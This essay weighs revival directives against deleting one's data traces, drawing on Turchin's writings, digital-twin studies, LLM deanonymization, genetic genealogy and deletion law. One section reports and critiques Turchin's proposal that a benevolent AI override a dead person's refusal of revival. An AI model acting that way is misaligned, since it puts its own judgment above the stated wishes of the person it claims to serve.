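Consenting to revival does have some benefit for a person who would enjoy a second life. Philosophers call it "mere addition" when lives worth living are added and everyone else's stay the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, it is reasonable to hold that this makes an outcome better, or at least no worse. The 9,000 benign revivals are mere additions. They are worth having for their own sake, but they do not help the teacher in the 700 futures where she suffers.

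### Directives compared with deletion

Deletion works differently from a directive because kind and cruel revivers both need traces of the person. Suppose the teacher deletes enough to halve her chances of both kind and cruel revival. The table compares this with an enforced directive and an unenforced one.

| Precaution (all figures invented) | Benign revivals | Hostile revivals | Hostile share |
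|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,300 | 700 | 7% |
| Directive without enforcement | 300 | 700 | 70% |
| Directive, with enforcement that stops half the hostile revivers | 300 | 350 | 54% |
| Deletion that halves both | 4,650 | 350 | 7% |
| Deletion and a directive without enforcement | 150 | 350 | 70% |

Enforcement and deletion each leave 350 hostile revivals, but the hostile share is 54 per cent under enforcement and 7 per cent under deletion. The share is therefore a poor guide to how safe she is.

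For a person who would welcome benign revival and fears only hostile revival, Turchin's practical advice is sound, although his reason for it is not. A directive that nobody enforces prevents 9,000 revivals she would have welcomed and none of those she fears. If the risk of hostile revival worries her enough to act, she should delete her traces, even though this means giving up benign revivals too.

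A directive makes good sense for someone who doesn't want to come back at all. She may feel that one life was enough, or dislike the thought of her children living with a copy of her. She wanted to prevent the 9,000 revivals, and the directive does that without destroying the family's photographs.

A directive also makes sense for someone who fears incompetence. If a tenth of benign revivals end in traps, as supposed in the previous section, she faces 1,630 terrible outcomes without a directive, 930 of them botched benign revivals. Well-meaning but incompetent revivers obey directives. If the directive stops them in the same proportion as competent ones, only 30 of the 930 traps remain and the total falls to 730. The directive prevents 900 traps but also 8,100 good revivals, so it is worthwhile if she thinks a trap is more than nine times as bad as a good revival is good. Turchin overlooks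 this benefit by dividing revivers only by whether they respect her wishes.

The commenter on *Sideloading* proposes a middle course between refusal and general consent, in which a person consents only to revivers who meet listed conditions, or only to those they have personally approved. A reviver who would obey a refusal would presumably obey conditions too, so the teacher might keep out many of the bunglers and still let in the competent. The commenter warns that revivers may satisfy the wording of a condition and defeat its purpose, but conditional consent at least gives a bad actor no blanket permission to cite. The commenter would also disregard any consent a reconstruction gives afterwards, since whoever runs it can easily get it to agree.

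Once the teacher has signed a directive, she has more reason to delete her archive as well. With 300 benign revivals left and 700 hostile ones, the break-even ratio drops from about 13 to 0.43, so being reconstructable now has a negative expected value for her even if a hostile revival is only half as bad as a benign one is good.

Deletion might prevent a smaller share of hostile revivals than of benign ones, because a tormentor might settle for a rougher copy than a loving relative would accept. If deletion stopped half the benign revivals but only a tenth of the hostile ones, 4,650 benign and 630 hostile revivals would remain, and the hostile share would rise to 12 per cent. Kind revivers might also take a wiped archive as a sign that she did not want to return. Even then, she would face fewer hostile revivals than if she had kept everything.

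When Turchin applied his argument to people who decline cryonics, another respondent noticed that declining can work like deleting data. If revival requires a frozen brain, an AI that ignores people's wishes still can't revive someone who was never frozen. The teacher's note doesn't offer this protection because it leaves the archive intact.

### Reading a refusal as consent

Turchin suggests that a benevolent AI should probably not take a fearful person's refusal literally. It should work out what she would have wanted if she had known how refusing changes her odds, and revive her if she would have agreed.

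This argument has some merit. If a patient refuses a drug because of a false belief about its side effects, a good doctor doesn't just accept the refusal. But the doctor can correct the mistake and ask again, which nobody can do with the dead. The teacher also may not have made a mistake. She may have understood that hostile revivers would ignore her refusal, and cared about the number of hostile revivals, which her refusal did not increase. An AI that revived her anyway would be replacing her way of counting with Turchin's.

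Turchin's proposal also conflicts with the warning it is based on. Refusing revival raises the hostile share only if benevolent AIs obey the refusal. If they all adopt the proposal and revive her anyway, the figures return to 9,300 and 700, and her directive does not change her odds or prevent the revivals she refused.

Turchin would honor some refusals. When an AI simulates history, he would let it replace people who objected to being simulated with characters that have no experiences. *Sideloading* is stricter about making chatbots of the dead. It asks relatives to know directly that the person was not against such experiments, or at least to have "counterfactual consent", a prediction made without running the model that the person would agree. Turchin and Sitelew themselves call this idea controversial.

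The teacher can make her directive harder to reinterpret by giving her reasons. If she writes that she knows hostile revivers will ignore the directive and that she refuses anyway, an AI can't claim she refused because she didn't know the argument.

### Outnumbering the hostile revivers

Turchin's second proposal is that benevolent AIs could rescue people from hostile ones, even in universes they cannot reach, by making many copies of the victims. Turchin, in *Back to the Future*, bases it on "indexical uncertainty", which is uncertainty about which of several copies one is. Suppose someone makes 100 copies of a person and shuts each in a box, 99 of the boxes being red on the outside and one green. According to the self-sampling assumption, each copy should reason as if it were a random pick from the hundred, and so be 99 per cent confident that its box is red. The rescue applies this to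 a person's next moment of experience:

1. A hostile AI is tormenting the teacher.
2. A benevolent AI somewhere else creates 1,000 copies of her as she would be a moment later, remembering the pain but no longer feeling it.
3. The hostile AI continues the torment, which gives her one more possible next moment. The pain has stopped in 1,000 of the 1,001, so she should be about 99.9 per cent confident of relief.
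4. The benevolent AI gives the copies happy lives and repeats the procedure for the version still in torment.

Turchin argues that even one copy per step would be enough, because after ten steps her chance of still being with the hostile AI would be 1 in 1,024. The benevolent AI can't see who is suffering in another universe, so it would have to make copies for every possible victim. Turchin proposes dividing this enormous task among AIs in many universes, each choosing its part at random.

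*Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, an earlier version, had the AI copy the moment of agony, which would have multiplied the suffering by a thousand. A commenter replied that something may have "gone terribly wrong" with a plan to prevent suffering by simulating huge amounts of it. Turchin then changed the plan so that the copies begin at the moment of relief.

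The revised plan rests on four assumptions:

- Everything possible exists somewhere, so there are enough universes to share the work.
- A later experience belongs to the teacher if it includes memories of her earlier ones, even with no physical or causal connection between them.
- Her chance of finding herself as a particular kind of copy depends on how many copies of that kind there are.
- Benevolent AIs have vastly more computing power than hostile ones. The earlier version assumes a million times more.

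Critics have mostly attacked the assumption about identity. In one online exchange, Turchin imagined saving a prisoner awaiting execution in a remote fortress by creating 1,000 copies of him somewhere safe. His critic answered that 1,000 new people would feel saved and the prisoner would still be executed. Turchin replied that consciousness doesn't need to travel to the copies because it is already there, just as breaking one of two bottles of water leaves water in the other. But the water in the broken bottle is still lost, and the critic was asking about the original prisoner, who still dies. Turchin and Chernyakov accept in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* that nobody can currently measure whether a copy of a person is that person.

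The assumption about counting copies is just as uncertain. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) asks whether two copies of the same computer program have twice as much experience as one or only the same amount, and whether a person who runs on three processors at once counts three times. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* discusses an "Ignore-Copies" view, supported by an argument that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined. If extra identical copies count for nothing, making 1,000 of them instead of one doesn't improve the teacher's odds.

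Turchin expects evil AIs to be rare because they would result from unlikely accidents, such as a minus sign replacing a plus sign in a benevolent AI's goals. He adds that most people are not in agony now, which would be surprising if 99 per cent of all observers were being tortured. These arguments fall far short of showing that benevolent AIs have a millionfold advantage. He also concedes that a hostile AI could probably keep hold of one randomly chosen victim by spending all its universe's resources on that person.

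Turchin says that the cure rests on almost the same assumptions that make eternal torment possible, so anyone who accepts the danger should accept the cure. But hostile revival requires only one universe and one hostile party able to do it, and it harms someone whichever view of personal identity is correct.

Even if all four assumptions are true, the rescue improves the victim's odds without reducing the number of moments of torment. A commenter on *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty* objected that the person who suffered has still suffered, and that an AI could do as much good by creating happy people with no connection to the victim. Turchin replied that adding up suffering this way ignores how long it lasts for each sufferer, and that his plan gives each of them an immediate way out. The plan does so only if the copies' relief is the victim's own,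 which is the point in dispute. Turchin opposes building the plan into an AI before the AI has proved benevolent, because a mistake could cause the kind of suffering it was meant to cure.

Someone who believes in the rescue should word her directive carefully, because an AI that obeyed a total ban on copies would have to leave her out. Turchin also argues that deletion is useless against a hostile AI that creates every possible mind, because such an AI doesn't need traces of a person. This is correct, but it gives the teacher no reason to keep her archive. Keeping or deleting it won't affect that AI, so she should decide based on the revivers who do need it.

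Turchin has put a file describing his personality on the internet and consented to any experiments with it, because he believes that many happy copies will make him less likely to be one in pain. The commenter on *Sideloading* doubts that most of the copies would be happy, since people currently treat chatbot characters as playthings and may treat copies of one another the same way. The commenter suggests that someone who wanted only happy copies could keep the data private and use it only to make them.

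## How much would have to be erased

Deleting traces protects the teacher only if too little remains for a reviver to use. If a reviver could manage with a tenth of her archive, deleting half of it would not protect her. Nobody knows how much a future AI would need. The best available guides are Turchin's theory about which facts matter and a growing number of experiments in which language models imitate living people, which is much easier than reviving dead ones.

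### Which facts matter

Turchin explains the inverse problem with a list of numbers. Anyone who sees 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 can guess that the rule is squaring, because the rule is simple and the list is long enough to reveal it. A brain is complex, and the record of its behaviour is short by comparison. Turchin estimates that describing all its connections would take about 10^16 bytes, while everything a person says and does in seventy years takes about 2 × 10^12 bytes, 5,000 times less. He concludes that an AI probably couldn't recover the teacher's wiring from her behaviour and should instead aim for a system that thinks and acts as she did.

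That would take far less data. Turchin cites a 1986 estimate that conscious memory holds about 125 megabytes and others that run to several gigabytes, and settles on one gigabyte. Much of that is trivial or common to everybody, so he guesses that about 10 megabytes of "essential memories" might be enough. Someone who types 250 words a day for twenty years produces roughly that much text, though much of it will be about routine matters.

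In Turchin's scheme, the most useful facts about a person predict a lot of her behaviour, distinguish her from other people, and matter to her or to those who know her. The number of fingers she has is predictive but doesn't distinguish her, while the shape of her little fingernail is distinctive but doesn't matter to anyone. A preference for Vermeer over Raphael is worth recording even though she rarely has a chance to act on it.

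Each fact about a person narrows the set of possible minds. In Turchin's example, learning that someone was born a woman removes almost half of them. A fact that halves the set carries one bit of information, and 33 such independent facts can single out one person among eight billion, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. Turchin's guess of ten megabytes is 80 million bits. If it is anywhere near right, rebuilding the teacher takes millions of times more information than identifying her, so she could delete enough to prevent a reconstruction and still be easy to identify.

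Facts also overlap, so deleting one helps only to the extent that the remaining traces don't imply it. If the teacher deletes her payslips but keeps her emails about her pupils, anyone who reads the emails can still tell what her job was.

### How close a copy has to be

Turchin's strict standard requires 99.9 per cent similarity of behaviour, because he guesses that people lose about 0.1 per cent of their personal data during a night's sleep. His mild standard allows as much difference as forgetting the past year, which he thinks could mean losing more than half of one's memories. The copy would still need to keep most of the person's core information, such as her name, native language, family and address. Her friends would have to recognise the copy as her, and so would she, if she could somehow look inside it. He accepts that only the mild standard is realistic for reconstruction from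 traces, because people rarely record the last part of their lives in detail.

All of this is speculative. Turchin himself says the 0.1 per cent figure needs more research, and nobody can measure what percentage of a person's behaviour, let alone her thoughts, a copy reproduces.

The mild standard is the more worrying of the two for someone considering deletion, because a copy can meet it more easily. Much of the core it requires is in public records and in the memories of the teacher's family, where she can't delete it. A copy can also lack about half of everything else and still meet the standard. If the mild standard is right, deleting half the archive might make no difference to whether the copy counts as her.

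### Models of living people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, ran one of the first large tests of whether a language model can imitate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on society. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always answer the same way each time.

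The 2024 version reported that the models matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched themselves. A 2026 revision repeated the test with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% |
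| Demographic details such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the person's interview | 67.1% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent by the same measure (59.3 divided by 79.5, on the revision's figures) without any information about the individual.

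The third row suggests that partial deletion wouldn't help much. A fifth of an average transcript, about 1,300 words, kept three quarters of the improvement that the whole interview gave over demographic details. However, the researchers cut the transcripts at random, so a little probably survived about most subjects. Someone who deleted everything she had ever written about religion might hide her religious views better. Disguising one's style wouldn't help much. When the researchers reduced the interviews to bullet points, which removed each person's way of talking, the models still matched 68.7 per cent of answers.

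The interviews did not help the models predict behaviour in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The models' predictions were no more accurate than assuming that everyone made the average choice.

Other tests have gone worse. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes models of more than 2,000 people, called "digital twins", based on their answers to over 500 questions. The twins were 72 per cent accurate on questions held back for testing, which is 88 per cent of the accuracy with which people matched their own answers when asked again. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's on the response scale, with 1 as a perfect score. The twins averaged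 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

Hundreds of answers therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy that 14 facts gave. They helped a little in predicting who would answer higher or lower than others. The twins' answers correlated with the humans' at 0.20, against 0.145 for the demographic models, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

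Park and colleagues answered this criticism in their revision. Their best-informed simulations agreed with the person being simulated 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time, so the simulations had captured something specific to that person. The two results are compatible if a twin does well on questions close to what the person has already talked about and badly on new ones. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but still found that participants had stated the answer to about one question in ten during the interview and had given some basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

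The studies from 2026 are no more encouraging for anyone hoping to revive a person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their own writing, which is closer to the teacher's case than a survey is. Most models' estimates stayed near the population average or the model's own default guess. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits. The study also warns that a low average error proves little, because a model can achieve one by predicting near-average scores for everyone. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that in tests on the Psych-201 benchmark, telling an ordinary chatbot to play a particular person did not improve its predictions about that person. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds models of real people from interviews that were already in the public domain and were not recorded for this purpose, but notes that the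 field still lacks the data and tests to do this at scale.

Turchin is better documented than any of these participants, and he could correct the model of himself. In *Sideloading*, he estimates that it gets 70 per cent of facts about him right and captures 20 per cent of his manner, and that its ability to produce original insights is "near zero". These estimates are his own impressions, formed with help from two friends. The model also made him cruder and more aggressive than he is, apparently because a stereotype of men of his age and nationality overrode the details he had supplied.

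### From survey answers to a mind

A model could match every answer the teacher gave on these tests and still contain no information about her classroom, so even a perfect score would be far from a reconstruction. Random guessing gets 35 per cent of the General Social Survey questions right, which suggests about three options per question, so 150 answers contain a few hundred bits. Turchin puts a person's essential memories at 80 million bits.

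A model could also match a person's answers for the wrong reasons. Squaring 1 through 5 gives 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, but so does the formula n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5), whose sixth number is 156 instead of 36. Similarly, two quite different minds can agree on everything in a survey and disagree on the next question. The failures on new subjects and on games with real money seem to be examples of this problem, although longer and more varied records would reduce it.

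But the weak results don't justify keeping the archive, because they measure what language models could extract from the records in 2025 and 2026, not how much the records contain. Turchin compares some traces to a cryptographic hash, a code that identifies a file but doesn't let anyone recover it. Handwriting, for example, identifies its writer, but nobody can work back from it to the skill in the writer's brain. Turchin expects that a superintelligence could. If he is right, the teacher's letters may already contain enough to rebuild her, and deleting them now would be the only way to prevent that.

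### Traces in other people's hands

The teacher's friends and relatives hold traces of her that she can't delete. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, tried to work out how much a person's contacts give away. They studied about 31 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each user mentioned most. For each user, they estimated how often an ideal algorithm could guess the next word the user would write. They calculated this upper limit from how repetitive and predictable the text was, without building such an algorithm, so the result doesn't depend on how good language models were at the time.

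The limit on accuracy averaged about 53 per cent using the user's own past posts, and was at least as high using only the posts of eight or nine contacts. Extrapolating to more contacts gave about 61 per cent from contacts alone and 64 per cent from contacts and user together. Bagrow and colleagues conclude that a platform could keep about 95 per cent of its potential accuracy about someone who deleted their account.

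That figure overstates how much the contacts know about the person. When the researchers replaced real contacts' posts with strangers' posts, the limit was still 51.2 per cent, because everyone uses common phrases and discusses the same news. Contacts' posts supply 9.6 of the 12.8 points above that baseline, or 75 per cent. They also contained less long-term information about a user than the user's own posts did, and someone reconstructing the teacher decades later would care more about her lasting traits than about what she was discussing in a particular week. Even so, if three quarters of what is individual in her public writing is also in her friends' posts, closing her account removes fairly little. The study can't show whether the same is true of thoughts she never shared with them.

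Relatives also carry much of her DNA. Each of her children has half of it, and two children together have about three quarters, so destroying every sample of her own would still leave most of her genome in the family. Siblings' DNA can also be used. Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *My sister's keeper?*, inferred people's genetic variants from a sibling's with 91.9 per cent accuracy, but only at sites where the sibling had two copies of the common variant and the rarer one made up at most a fifth of copies in the population. At such sites, always guessing two copies of the common variant would be right at least 64 per cent of the time without the sibling's data.

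DNA from more distant relatives can identify the source of an unlabelled sample. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) used data from 1.28 million customers of a genetic-testing service to project that about 60 per cent of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. An earlier version of the study, *Re-identification of genomic data using long range familial searches* (2018), estimated how far an investigator could then narrow the search. A match at that distance leaves about 850 possible relatives. Knowing roughly where the person lived reduces this to 369, knowing their age to within ten years then leaves 33, and knowing their sex leaves 16 or 17. With the exact year of birth, only one or two remain.

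Databases have grown a great deal since then. According to Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*, Erlich's results implied that a database of about three million people would be enough to identify almost any American of European descent. *Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs* (Tjader, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 53 million people worldwide had agreed to share their DNA data through five testing companies by 2025. It also cites more than 1,600 publicly reported police cases solved using genetic genealogy. Tracing someone through a third cousin can still mean investigating over 150 people and take more than 100 hours, according to *Comparison of Algorithms for Kinship Inference Using the Verogen ForenSeq® Kintelligence Kit*.

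A genome also falls far short of specifying a mind. Identical twins share a genome but are different people with different memories. DNA gives a reconstructor a starting point for simulating the teacher's development and a way to identify unlabelled samples as hers.

Language models can now do something similar with anonymous writing. The teacher might have posted on a forum for years under a false name and left that account out of her deletion because she thought nobody could connect it to her. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents summaries of 338 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links. The agents searched the web and correctly identified 226 of the owners, at a cost of $1 to $4 an account. About nine in ten of their guesses were right. These people had openly linked their forum accounts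 to their professional profiles, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide. But in another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into two sets at least a year apart, and their system matched the two sets for a third of the users, with almost no mistakes.

The system relies on details such as jobs, places and interests as well as on style, so rewording old posts would not be enough to defeat it. It also needs something to match the anonymous account to, so an agent has much less to compare if everything the teacher wrote under her own name is gone and her friends have kept none of it.

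Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments in Reddit's main film forum to the same people's comments in smaller ones. They succeeded for 3.1 per cent of those who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The study didn't test deletion, and people who discuss ten films may be easier to match for other reasons. But it suggests that a thinner record protects someone much better against being linked to an anonymous account than against having their opinions predicted. Park and colleagues could discard four fifths of an interview and still predict the person's opinions with little loss of accuracy.

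### Half an archive

A reviver who finds only half an archive may give up or may guess the rest. Turchin warns that people who don't help to make good replicas of themselves increase the share of bad ones. As with directives, the number of bad outcomes matters more than the share, but here the number can also rise, because a partial deletion could turn a revival that would have gone well into one that goes badly.

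The case against partial deletion depends on how often guessing at the missing records would produce a damaged mind. In the invented figures, a million futures contain 9,300 benign and 700 hostile revivals, and we can assume that all the benign ones would succeed with a full archive. If the teacher deletes enough to make a tenth of all revivers give up, 8,370 benign and 630 hostile revivals remain. If the missing records then cause a tenth of those benign revivals to produce damaged people who suffer, there are 837 more victims, and the number of terrible outcomes rises from 700 to 1,467. At that rate of damage, deletion reduces the number of terrible outcomes only if it makes more than 57 per cent of revivers give up. If the damage rate is one in a hundred, the threshold drops to about 12 per cent.

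Turchin's fear that random guesses would mostly produce damaged copies comes from a thought experiment by Paul Almond, in which a computer fills an empty brain-scan file with random ones and zeros from a quantum device. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, every possible file appears in some branch of the world, including the teacher's. A file of n bits has one exact copy, n versions with one wrong bit and n(n−1)/2 with two. For a file of only 10 megabytes, that is 80 million versions with one wrong bit and about 3 × 10^15 with two.

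These numbers are enormous, but the near misses would not necessarily suffer. A wrong bit might only change the colour of a remembered coat. Turchin points out that an adult brain loses about 1 per cent of its cortex every year while the person continues to function, so minds can evidently tolerate many small errors. Almost all files that are random throughout would be gibberish, as he also says, and there is no reason to think that gibberish would feel anything. The worrying cases are in between, where the reviver gets most of a mind right but guesses an important part badly.

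Turchin also quotes an objection from the commenter MakoYass, who argued that one can't randomise the parts of a person separately, because they all come from a single life. Someone assembled that way would have memories that contradict each other and skills they had never practised. An AI would have to simulate whole lives to find out which combinations could occur, which would take a lot of computing and recreate a great deal of misery. Turchin answers that the AI could randomise the life instead of the mind. If it doesn't know a dead man's surname, it picks one at random at the start of the simulation and lets him grow up with it, so his memories are consistent. This needs only one simulated life per person, but that person would still go through the pain of that life.

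A competent AI would have little reason to fill gaps at random. Today's models fill them with whatever is most typical, which is why so many digital twins resemble the average person and why Turchin's model of himself turned into a stereotype. If future revivers work in a similar way, a thinner archive would give them a more ordinary teacher rather than a damaged one. This is only weak evidence about revival, because a chatbot can give ordinary answers without having a mind that could be damaged. But it does suggest that the damage rate could be well below one in ten for careful revivers, though careless ones might not check their guesses at all.

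An ordinary woman with the teacher's name and someone else's childhood could suffer as much as the teacher could. Whether the deletion has protected the teacher herself depends on how similar a copy must be to count as her. If she cares only about her own future, she can stop deleting once any likely copy would fall short of the mild standard. If she also wants to spare the woman who might be made in her place, she has to delete so much that revivers don't think she is worth attempting. Even then, a reviver who is simulating everyone of her generation may go ahead with only her name.

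## Keeping fewer records and deleting the copies

A deletion that thorough is difficult because different people end up with copies of the same record. Suppose the teacher sends a former colleague a voice message. Within a few years there could be copies on both their phones, in two cloud accounts and their backups, in a web archive and in the training data of a language model. She can delete some of these herself, but for the rest she would need her colleague, a company or a court to act.

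### Choosing not to record

If she had phoned instead and neither of them had recorded the call, only their memories and the phone company's log would remain. Privacy lawyers call this data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more data than a purpose requires. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires it of organisations. Individuals can adopt it voluntarily, and its advantage is that nobody has to find and erase anything later.

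She could also have typed the message. A transcript of forty seconds of speech takes up roughly 600 bytes, and the compressed recording about 100,000. The extra data capture her accent, her mood and the sounds of her kitchen. Nobody knows how much a future reviver could learn from these details, but anyone can already use recordings like this to imitate her voice.

Keeping fewer records from now on won't remove the fifteen years of messages the teacher already has. The reduction also has to be drastic, because Park and colleagues' models lost little accuracy when they were given only part of an interview. A twenty-year-old who keeps few records from the start will benefit much more than the teacher will.

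### On the two phones

When she deletes the recording from her phone, the phone may only mark the space as free, leaving the recording recoverable. In *The Many Faces of Data Deletion*, Marco-Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2026) found that computer scientists use "deletion" for both recoverable and permanent removal. They quote another work's warning that a system may keep entries for an arbitrarily long time after users can no longer see them.

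Overwriting a file doesn't reliably erase it on phones and modern laptops, because they use flash memory. Flash cells wear out with use, so the device writes the new data to fresh cells and leaves the old data in place. Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, overwrote single files on such drives and then read the memory chips directly. Between 4 and 75 per cent of the files' contents remained.

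A full factory reset works better on a recent phone, because the phone encrypts everything it stores and the reset destroys the key. Physically destroying the chip also works. An American government standard that Marco-Pérez and colleagues cite defines successful erasure as making access "infeasible for a given level of effort". That definition is sensible for a stolen laptop, but a reviver in 2150 might be capable of far more effort than the standard was written to guard against.

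The colleague's phone has its own copy. Many messaging apps let a sender withdraw a message from both phones, often only for a limited time, but this doesn't remove copies that the colleague has saved or forwarded. The teacher can only ask people to delete whatever copies remain. The GDPR doesn't help her, because it exempts what individuals do with data for purely personal or household purposes.

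### In the cloud and its backups

Each phone copies the message to its owner's cloud account. The teacher can delete the copy in her account, and the provider will then remove it from its active servers and, over the following weeks or months, from its backups. She has no access to the colleague's account.

If a person asks a company to return a recording of them and the company keeps it, Article 17 of the GDPR gives them a right to have it erased. They can use this right when, for example, they withdraw the consent the company relied on or the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The company normally has a month to respond. It may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal duty or defend a legal claim, or if erasure would interfere with free expression or with archiving in the public interest.

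California's general deletion rule, *Requests to Delete* in the California Code of Regulations, requires permanent erasure but exempts archived and backup systems. It also lets a business keep whatever it obtained about a person from third parties. *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), from the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, describes a law that ends this second exception on 1 January 2027.

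These rights belong to living people, and the law on directives governs what an estate can demand after a death. The teacher should therefore make her requests herself, while she can still prove who she is and check whether anyone has answered.

A court can also override a deletion. Suppose she had asked a chatbot to tidy up the transcript. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) reports that OpenAI typically removes deleted chats within 30 days, and that Anthropic keeps them for up to 30 days unless the law requires longer. Character.AI, which hosts chatbots of fictional and real people, gives no clear timetable for deleting some of its data.

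In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the chatbot output it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. The order covered free accounts and most paid ones, though not those of large corporate customers, and it applied to people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI objected and lost. In October the judge approved an agreement between the two sides that released OpenAI from preserving most chats deleted after 26 September. OpenAI still had to hold what it had already saved and keep preserving chats from accounts the Times had flagged.

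For more than four months, OpenAI kept chats that millions of people had tried to delete. It stored them apart from its other data and restricted access to them, so the court order did not put them up for sale. But a company can keep a promise to delete data within 30 days only if no court orders it to preserve that data.

### What data brokers hold

Data brokers gather and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. They are unlikely to have the recording, but they probably have the teacher's phone number, her past addresses and some guesses about her interests. These would help a reviver work out her circumstances and recognise unlabelled records as hers. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that such data can reach foreign actors and developers of generative AI. It adds that some brokers have given the regulator false information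 about what they collect and where they send it.

California's Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website called DROP, which opened in January 2026. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. She enters identifying details such as her name, email address and phone number, and the site turns them into hashes, scrambled codes that don't reveal the originals.
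2. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download the list of hashes at least every 45 days.
3. Each broker scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
4. It deletes what it holds on the people it has matched, and must do so again if it later collects more.

CalPrivacy's regulations, *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, go further than most deletion rules by requiring brokers to delete the inferences they drew from the data, such as a guess about a person's religion. But brokers may keep public records and anything the person gave them directly. They also need not delete data from backups until they restore the backups or use them commercially.

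A broker can even satisfy the rule by "deidentifying" her data, which means removing whatever connects it to her. How well this works depends on who is trying to reconnect it. Lermen and colleagues showed that AI agents can already trace many forum accounts to their owners. Those accounts contained much more personal detail than a typical broker's file, but data made anonymous in 2026 may be traceable by 2056.

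Early results look good. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), published in October, reports that at least one broker had deleted data about 99 per cent of users, and that 100 or more brokers had done so for 70 per cent. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reported in late November that the scheme had more than 600,000 users, with an average of over 200 deletions each.

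However, the brokers report these deletions themselves. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a column on a privacy-app company's blog, points out that a broker can accurately report a record as deleted while lawfully keeping exempt data and backups. Tobin also quotes an October announcement that more than 150 of about 660 brokers had reported deleting a typical user's data. The rest may have had nothing on that person, or a file under an old phone number that didn't match.

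Before the new duties began, researchers tested brokers by sending them deletion and opt-out requests on behalf of people who did not exist (*Let My Data Go*, 2026). They found significant non-compliance and erroneous responses, and often could not tell whether a broker had considered a request. In June, The Markup asked readers to help test the new system (*Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026).

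Brokers now have more reason to comply. According to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?*, the penalty is $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored 600,000 requests would in theory owe $120 million a day. Independent audits begin in 2028. Until someone publishes one, the figures are good evidence that brokers are processing the requests but weaker evidence that the data are gone.

### Pages that anyone can copy

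Now suppose the colleague posted a transcript of the message on the school's anniversary page. The school takes it down when the teacher asks, but a web archive may already have copied the page. The Internet Archive, the best-known one, considers removal requests but decides for itself whether to grant them. Under Article 17, an organisation that has published someone's data and has to erase it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data, but the school can tell only those it knows about.

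Language models are often trained on data from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that articles publishers had asked it to remove were still in its archives. If newspapers with lawyers can't get their articles removed, a retired teacher probably can't get her transcript removed either. Even if Common Crawl did delete it, anyone who had downloaded an earlier version of the collection would still have a copy.

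Deleted social media posts can also leave traces in other people's replies. Mondal, Messias and colleagues (2016), in *Forgetting in Social Media*, found that more than 28 per cent of six-year-old public tweets were no longer accessible, because users had deleted them, closed their accounts or made them private. Other people's replies were still there, and the researchers used them to recover much of what the missing tweets had been about. If the teacher deletes a post but a friend's reply, "So sorry about your sister", stays up, a reader can guess what she wrote.

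Deleting a post can also draw attention to it. Some services watch social media for posts that disappear, since people tend to delete what embarrasses them. In *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Media Platforms*, Minaei, Mouli and colleagues (2021) showed that a machine-learning model could pick out damaging posts from among the deleted ones. They proposed that the platform also delete harmless posts that looked damaging, as decoys, so that an observer couldn't tell which deletions mattered. In their experiments on Twitter data, decoys that were chosen well enough kept a strong observer from picking out the damaging posts.

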